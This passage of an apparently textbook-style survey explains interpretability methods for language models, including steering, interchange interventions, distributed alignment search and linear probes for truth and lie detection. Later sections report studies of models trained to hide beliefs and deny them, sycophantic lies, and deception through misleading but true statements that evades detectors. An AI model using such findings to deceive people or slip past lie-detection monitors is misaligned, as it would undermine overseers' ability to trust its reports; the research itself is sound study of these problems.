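An activation may well carry both meaning and wording, in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The two are hard to separate because the word "died" can be the reason a scene is sad, and a writer who removed every word associated with grief could not describe a bereavement.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how long the influence of wording lasts. Their test uses three sentences. The anchor might be "A black cat sits beside a white dog", the paraphrase "Next to a white dog there is a black cat", and the distractor "A white cat sits beside a black dog". The distractor has exactly the same words as the anchor and a different meaning. With $D$ for the distance between two sentences' activations, a layer passes if

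$$D(\text{anchor}, \text{paraphrase}) < \min\{D(\text{anchor}, \text{distractor}),\; D(\text{paraphrase}, \text{distractor})\}$$

This test can distinguish meaning from topic, which paraphrases alone cannot, because a network that recorded only topics would fail it. Llama and Gemma models made errors at every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but still struggled when it changed only a colour or who did what to whom.

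Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover each token from its own activation. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network, then became somewhat easier before getting harder again near the output. Distractors also caused the most errors in the middle layers. Sentences can therefore have similar activations because they share words, even in a layer where a linear probe has trouble recovering those words. The models also did worse on several standard tests of meaning in roughly the same layers. These results are in some tension with the high similarity between paraphrases that Acevedo and colleagues found in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, but their test had no distractors, and the models were different.

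If wording and meaning always both affect a reading, researchers can measure how much each one matters. Suppose a message from someone trapped in a lift has a projection of 4.0 on a fear vector. A paraphrase without the word "afraid" has a projection of 3.6, and a message that reuses nearly all the original words to describe a safety drill has a projection of 1.0. Changing the wording moved the projection by 0.4 and changing the meaning moved it by 3.0, so the vector mostly tracks meaning. But an alarm set to go off at 3.8 would still miss the paraphrase.

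## What does changing the internal state prove?

A fear vector can track meaning well without influencing what the model writes. To test for this influence, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to classify the conclusions researchers can draw. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

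Their example is the refusal of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from the model's activations provides an association, which supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from them. An intervention sets the activation to a chosen value and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. This shows what the edit does on the kinds of prompt tested, but not whether it would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A counterfactual concerns one past run, in this case one where the model complied with a harmful request. It identifies what change to the activation would have made the model refuse, and the answer holds only for that run.

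Researchers can test a counterfactual in a network by rerunning the same prompt with one change, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed, because later layers react to the edit. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes".

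### Ablation, steering and interchange

Let $u$ be a direction of length one and $h$ an activation. Ablation removes the component of $h$ along $u$ and, in one version, puts back that component's average value $m$ over ordinary texts:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + m\,u$$

Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction, whatever was there before:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

An interchange needs two inputs. The model processes the base with the edit, and the source supplies the new value:

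$$h_b' = h_b + (u\cdot h_s - u\cdot h_b)\,u$$

Suppose the reading on the fear direction is 6 for the break-in prompt, 0.5 for a prompt about a quiet evening, and 1 on average. Ablating fear from the break-in prompt lowers its reading to 0, or to 1 if the average is put back. The second version is usually safer, since real texts may never produce a reading of 0. Steering the quiet-evening prompt with $\alpha = 6$ raises its reading to 6.5, while an interchange from the break-in prompt sets it to 6.

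If ablation removes the emergency advice, that component was needed to produce it on those prompts. An interchange that makes the advice appear on the quiet evening shows that the component was enough to produce it. A component can be enough without being needed, because another pathway may produce the same output. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a steering vector a control handle. A vector that makes a model more honest doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for honesty, because the vector may mix several concepts.

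### An interchange on sums

An interchange can test a specific hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $a+b+c$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $a+b$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $c$. The base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the location holds 4 + 5 = 9 in the source, and copying its contents into the base should give 9 + 3 = 12.

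One answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the source is three larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A less regular source, such as 4 + 7 + 9, tells the possibilities apart:

| What the location holds | Answer with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with source 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
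| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which for single digits means a million ordered pairs. Write $C$ for the algorithm, $S$ for its variable $a+b$, $N$ for the network and $L$ for the location. The requirement is then

$$C_{S\leftarrow S(x')}(x) = N_{L\leftarrow L(x')}(x) \quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

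An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a neural network if it describes the network more simply and changing any of the algorithm's variables always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

Real networks seldom meet this standard, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy can be low even if the network answers every ordinary input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an interchange accuracy of 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong result.

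### Searching for the right direction

The location in the sums example could be a group of neurons, but a network may spread one variable over neurons that also carry others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with two neurons that take two inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

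The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If $h_1$ held the first input, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the output true. The sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. The swap fails because the neuron values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs. Rotating back gives each input its own coordinate, and copying the first coordinate then makes the output true.

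Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed, rotates both activations with a table $R$, replaces $k$ of the base's rotated entries with the source's, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(D\,R\,h_s + (I-D)\,R\,h_b\big)$$

$D$ selects the $k$ entries to replace, and $I-D$ keeps the rest. Training adjusts $R$ so that the output matches the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs. They still use the method on language models, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

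Swapping a state can change the output as predicted every time without showing what the state represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. They hypothesised that an internal state represented whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping that state between inputs gave 100% interchange accuracy. But they also found that the state could be split into representations of the two words. Moving both words also moves the relation between them, so the swaps would have succeeded whether or not the model had computed the relation at that point.

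### Learning a subspace from a stated rule

Distributed alignment search requires a complete algorithm and the correct answer for every swapped pair. Muratore and Mathis pointed out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) that interchange accuracy uses only the algorithm's final answer. In their method, a researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them.

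For example, the base prompt asks what colour coconuts are and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the right option. If the source is another question whose right option is fourth, then under the rule the model should answer "A" to the base prompt after the edit. Researchers then use training to search for a subspace (a small set of directions) that produces this result when swapped. The training targets come from the model's own probabilities for the source's options, so no answer key is needed.

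With equal data and training, this method did about as well as distributed alignment search, but it was better at reproducing the model's mistakes. A test of what the model's state represents should reproduce the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the swap carried over the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that the subspace they find may not be unique and that it could work through a pathway unrelated to the variable they named.

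### When steering only promotes a word

Whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the fear vector $v$ points partly along $w$, the token vector for "panic". Leaving aside the rescaling step, steering then raises that token's final score by

$$\Delta s = \alpha\, v\cdot w$$

even if no layer ever reads the vector. With $\alpha = 3$ and $v\cdot w = 2$, the score rises by 6, which multiplies the odds of "panic" over an unaffected word by about 400. A reply full of the word "panic" is therefore poor evidence that the model used a representation of fear.

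It is better to measure an outcome that does not contain the word, such as whether the model advises leaving the flat now or waiting until morning. The swap of France for China that produced "Beijing" had such an outcome, as did the edit from "reward" to "penalty" that produced more odd numbers. If the outcome is a choice between A and B, researchers should also swap the letters in half the trials, in case the vector promotes one letter. They can also subtract the added $\alpha v$ just before the final scoring step, which leaves only the changes that the layers made in response to the addition.

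Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can also disrupt the model, so researchers usually compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. Suppose the fear vector raises the share of replies with emergency advice from 10% to 60%. If a hundred random vectors raise it to 12% on average and never above 20%, the effect depends on the fear vector's direction. If they raise it to 45% on average, most of the effect comes from disrupting the model. As with random directions for autoencoders, the random vectors should match the spread of real activations. Researchers could make such vectors by subtracting the average activation of one randomly chosen group of texts from that of another and rescaling the result to the fear vector's length.

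In a related comparison of subspaces, Muratore and Mathis trained a controller to make a model choose whichever of four options they asked for. It succeeded 94.8% of the time in the subspace trained with it, 34.2% in a random subspace of the same size, and 83.9% in a subspace made from principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The principal components beat random directions by a wide margin even though nobody had chosen them for their relation to the model's choice, so such a margin is only weak evidence that a subspace is specific to a concept.

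### States the model never enters

An edit can also create an activation that no real input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose real activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swapping entries can cause this for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues found this divergence in real models with mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search.

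Divergence doesn't by itself invalidate a result, because the rest of the network may not respond to it. The danger is that it activates something that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues show this in a small network that answers A if any of three neurons is active and B otherwise. They steered B inputs with the difference between the average A and average B activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
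|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, type 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, type 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, type 1, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, type 2, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The network answers A for both steered inputs, but for type 1 that answer comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive for every real input. The outputs alone don't show this, and they suggest that the vector captures what makes an input an A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces the expected answer in one context and an unrelated answer, C, in another.

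Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states lie from natural ones and testing each edit in varied contexts. They also modified distributed alignment search by adding a penalty that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a Llama-based language model, the penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy, although it can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

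### A dormant pathway, and a dispute about it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can succeed through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit tracks $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output. If the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the swap left the third unit unchanged. This happens because the difference in the first unit moves the second away from 0 when we swap along their shared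 direction.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over. The right next word is then "Mary", the name that appears only once. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. They measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, with 100% meaning no preference:

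| Part swapped in GPT-2 | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer didn't help, but swapping one direction within it had a clear effect. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output. The layer has 3,072 neurons and its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the neuron space is disconnected from the output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check for dependence on a disconnected part.

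Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer, would also fail the check. When they remove the unit's disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining vector at a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as the formula for a swap requires, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the check works.

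They are right, though, on the broader point that losing some of the effect after removing a direction's disconnected part does not prove an illusion. Real activations vary in disconnected directions too, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable may have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They object that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true near even odds, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in the measure would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1. The MLP direction had a real effect on the model, though too small to change most answers. Both groups found that a direction in the residual stream works much better, and anyone relying on interchange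 accuracy alone would have chosen the residual stream direction.

### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations to match activations to an algorithm's variables, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way. More flexible maps could capture such variables, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that each activation still identifies its input exactly and that each possible output has an activation that produces it. In effect, the map can then recover the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that produces it.

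Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only in fully trained models. Flexible probes have the same problem, and a comparison with random networks reveals it in both cases.

Testing on new inputs exposes it as well. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, but admit that they have no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Researchers may not have missed much so far by using only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then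 knew of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds a neuron that has no effect on the model's output and combines it, at 45 degrees, with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb. This is the same trick as in the toy network, so researchers still need to check for disconnected parts when a rotation scores well.

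### When nothing happens

Null results can mislead too. Suppose ablating one component lowers the score of the right answer by 3, but a later component that normally has little effect compensates by raising it by 2.8. The researcher measures a fall of 0.2 and may conclude that the first component hardly matters. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that language models have such backup components. One remedy is to repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original values, which would reveal the full fall of 3.

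Information can also be spread across several components, so that editing just one of them doesn't work. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues ran interchanges on the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) of one layer. Each head scored 0% by itself, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%, but the attention output of the whole layer scored about 48%. Testing only one head at a time would have suggested that attention in this layer had nothing to do with the task.

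A partial effect can also indicate that the model has another way to reach its answer. Muratore and Mathis tested their position subspace on questions with digits as labels. When a digit-labelled question was the source, the answer to the base question moved to the source's position in more than 92% of pairs. When a digit-labelled question was the base, its answer moved to the source's position in fewer than half, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace evidently carries the position, but the model doesn't rely on it alone to answer those questions.

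When a search finds little, the search itself may have failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of distributed alignment search to look for the carry in four-digit addition. On 64 new pairs, swaps gave the predicted answer once in one version of the model and eight times in another. The search covered four layers and two positions, so the model may store the carry elsewhere. It may also spread the carry over several positions, encode it non-linearly, or have no separate state for it. Running the same search for something the model must use, such as one of the digits, would help interpret the result. If that search also failed, the null result for the carry would be very weak evidence that the model has no separate state for it.

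## Does the interpretation hold on new inputs and in other models?

A direction that passes every intervention test on one set of prompts may represent something else on another. Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples, but if they split one dataset at random, the training and test examples share the same templates, topics and accidental patterns.

Suppose a probe for truth trains on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". In the true ones, the city and country also tend to occur together in ordinary text. A probe could rely on that and still do well on held-out statements, just as a fear probe could rely on the word "afraid". Let $T$ be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if not, let $A$ be 1 if the two names go together and 0 if not, and suppose the probe's score is $aT + bA$. In negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is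 not in Japan", $A$ is $1-T$, and the score becomes

$$s = b + (a-b)\,T$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, every false statement now scores higher than every true one, and the AUC is 0. An AUC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe measures something whose relation to truth has reversed.

These are the main tests beyond held-out examples, roughly in order of how far they depart from the training data:

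| Test | Example for the city probe | Shortcut it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| New template | "France contains the city of Paris" | Word order |
| New topic | "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" | Knowledge of geography only |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Japan" | Names that go together |
| Other language | The same statement in Finnish | English wording |
| Other speaker | A claim by a character who believes the Earth is flat | Whatever the speaker accepts |
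| Realistic conversation | A claim made after twenty messages | Short, isolated statements |
| Other model | The whole procedure repeated | An accident of one network |

### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several topics, and the probes also worked on a topic left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of their training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably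 learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

Later that year, Marks and Tegmark reported much better transfer with simpler statements and LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They trained probes on sentences stating that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested the probes on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were more than 95% accurate. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is good evidence that the probes were not tied to one topic or template.

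Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes were good at telling true statements from false ones where true statements tended to be likely, but worse than chance where they tended to be unlikely, so likelihood alone can't explain the success of the truth probes. Their interventions separated truth from likelihood less clearly. When they tried to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat false translations as true, adding a truth direction produced 85% of the full effect, but adding a direction from the likely-text data produced 70%. All their statements were also uncontroversial, so the probes could be detecting what people commonly believe.

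The choice of layer explains some of the conflicting results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were almost perfect on held-out statements from layer 4 of 32 onward, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUC on negated statements was about 0. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. Choosing the earliest layer with excellent held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst layers for negation. Layer choice can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

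### How to read a transfer table

Researchers who have several datasets can train a probe on each one and test it on all of them. In this invented example, each row is a training set and each column a test set:

| AUC | Cities | Negated cities | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Negated cities | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Numbers | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The ordinary held-out scores, on the diagonal, are identical, so they give no reason to prefer any probe. The other cells show that only the probe trained on numbers transfers well. Reporting only the average of these cells, 0.53, would hide the most useful information in the table. That average looks like guessing, but no single cell is at chance level, and in two of them the probe gets almost every answer backwards.

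Perfect results can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 in all nine cells of a table covering lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts per subject. But only the topic varies. All the lies came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Probes transfer less consistently when the lies are more varied. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on each of six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies. The probes averaged 0.983 on data from the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 scores on other datasets were below 0.5.

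AUC measures only whether lies score higher than honest answers, but a working detector also needs a threshold. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUC of 0.936 on a dataset in which the model denies knowing things it knows, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. An error in setting the threshold can also inflate a result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated an earlier study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. They found an error in how its code set the threshold and got 73.2% after correcting it.

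### When the probe follows a companion of truth

When a probe fails on new data, the simplest explanation is that it learned a property that correlated with truth in the training data but not in the new data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given in character and some as the usual assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the assistant.

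At first, each false answer followed a character prompt and each true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, they set truth against obedience: the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer had them. These are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

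| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes score well only when the prompts differ. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, the last one, was trained on data that included questions where the model was told to answer incorrectly, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. As they note, this makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising. Its 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no character prompts. However, some companion properties are still unknown. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?"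 probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of suspected companion properties but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model has answered a quiz question correctly, and tried to stop them from relying on properties that accompany correctness, such as answer length. They put "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Answer length then predicts nothing by itself, because right and wrong answers each appear equally often with both words. Probes trained this way on one quiz collection scored 0.57 to 0.74 on two others, and did better than ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. On held-out questions from the original collection, the ordinary probes did better in two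 of the three models, so choosing by that score would usually have selected the probe that transferred worse.

The design doesn't fully exclude length as a cue, though. A non-linear probe could output "agrees" whenever a short answer comes before "True" or a long answer comes before "False". If 80% of right answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long, this rule is correct 80% of the time. The ordinary probes also read a different token, so the reason for the better transfer is uncertain.

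### When a concept has several directions

A probe can also fail because the model represents different kinds of truth along different directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and about the same on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

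Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain can fail to find it. That is a good reason not to treat failed transfer as proof that no common direction exists. But a probe that succeeds on every domain it was trained on doesn't prove that one exists either. Suppose factual truth lies along (1, 0) and honesty towards a user along (0, 1). A probe along (1, 1) could detect both, even though the model has no state common to the two. To rule this out, researchers would have to leave one kind of lie out of the joint probe's training data and then test the probe on it.

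Their steering results fit this possibility. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased the preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

Several probes may detect deception better than one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound, but their tests on synthetic data suggest it is achievable if the type of deception is known beforehand.

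### When the labels don't match the model's own distinction

Incorrect labels can also cause a low score. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, or may learn to give the answer automatically. Neither is a lie on the usual definition, which requires saying something one believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of specially trained models and, in most of them, found little evidence that the models believed their claims were false.

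They therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but when asked, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The detectors that read activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. Guessing would score 0.5.

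Bad labels are a less plausible explanation for the probes' failure here, since the belief appears in the reasoning and also affects other tasks. In their summary of *Did you lie?*, the researchers report that the best of these probes still worked when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same lie about gender. This suggests that the extra training broke the probe. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

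The label "deceptive" can also cover statements that aren't lies. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss.

### Longer conversations and other models

Most of these tests use short exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. The meaning of a direction may also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a probe can classify a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The change mostly affects claims about the topic of the conversation, not generic facts.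 Researchers who check a probe only on facts like the capital of France could therefore miss it.

Al Zami and colleagues ran one of the strictest tests of wording and repeated it in other models. They compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama, all worded "I do not know the answer." Three directions built from deceptive and honest characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while random directions reached 0.733. Most of the apparent lie detection on the full dataset therefore came from the wording of denials.

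The researchers also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical sentences. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions rather than what the model knows. Still, it comes closer than the character directions to capturing the difference between a lie and an honest denial.

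### Do different models arrange concepts in the same way?

Repeating a method in a second model shows whether the method works there, but not whether the two models have similar representations. Their vectors aren't directly comparable because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "puppy" is (0.8, 0.6) in one model, while they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in another. The corresponding entries all differ, but the cosine between the two words is 0.8 in both models, and rotating the first model's vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second model's. Two concept spaces match up to a rotation if a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) maps every concept's vector in one model to its vector in the other.

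With $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the vectors of word $t$ in the two models, researchers look for the rotation that brings the pairs closest together:

$$\min_{R}\;\sum_t \lVert R\,a_t - b_t\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } R^\top R = I$$

Researchers then test $R$ on words they did not use to find it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a November 2026 study by Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow, did this with J-lens vectors, which show how strongly an internal state promotes each word.

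The researchers first compared the angles between the vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models, using a score that is 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for identical ones. Models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, and 0.002 after the researchers shuffled the words. However, the token vectors from the models' final step scored 0.64 without any contribution from the layers, so those vectors already accounted for much of the agreement.

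Rotated vectors also changed a model's output. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text. They used such differences to replace the object in the model's representation of one half of a picture, and the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests.

Qwen3-VL had trained on images paired with text, so the researchers repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Adding a rotated word vector raised the odds of the matching class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. In log-odds, this increase was only 23% of what the classifier's own vector produced, and closely related classes shared about two thirds of the increase. The match is therefore better for broad categories than for specific ones.

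Shared training data could produce much of this agreement. Language models learn from many of the same web pages, where "dog" and "puppy" appear in similar contexts. When Murphy and Brostow removed what two standard measures of word statistics could predict, the agreement between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, but those measures don't capture every regularity in text. The image classifiers weren't trained on text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and labelled their photographs. Vision models trained without such labels agreed with language models in J-space no better than models with random layers did. The missing labels could be the reason, but so could the method, because these vision models had no word or class outputs of their own for the lens to use.

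Agreement between models also doesn't rule out that both learned to represent a correlated property along with the intended one. If both models' fear vectors include darkness, for example, a rotation will still map one onto the other. Researchers who found similar emotion vectors in a second model would still have to repeat the tests for correlated properties in each model, such as testing it on a burglary set at noon.

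## When does an internal state represent something?

Suppose a state in a language model is high for frightening texts and low for calm ones, whatever the wording, and changing it changes the model's replies as expected. Whether the state also represents fear still matters, because only a state that represents fear can misrepresent it, as in the earlier case of the comedy script. A state can carry a great deal of information without being able to misrepresent anything.

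### Smoke and smoke alarms

Smoke carries information about fire, because seeing smoke makes a fire more likely. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, the mutual information between a state $R$ and a feature $z$:

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of $R$, the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the surprise that remains once $z$ is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. But representation usually isn't symmetric. A map represents Toronto, for example, but Toronto doesn't represent the map.

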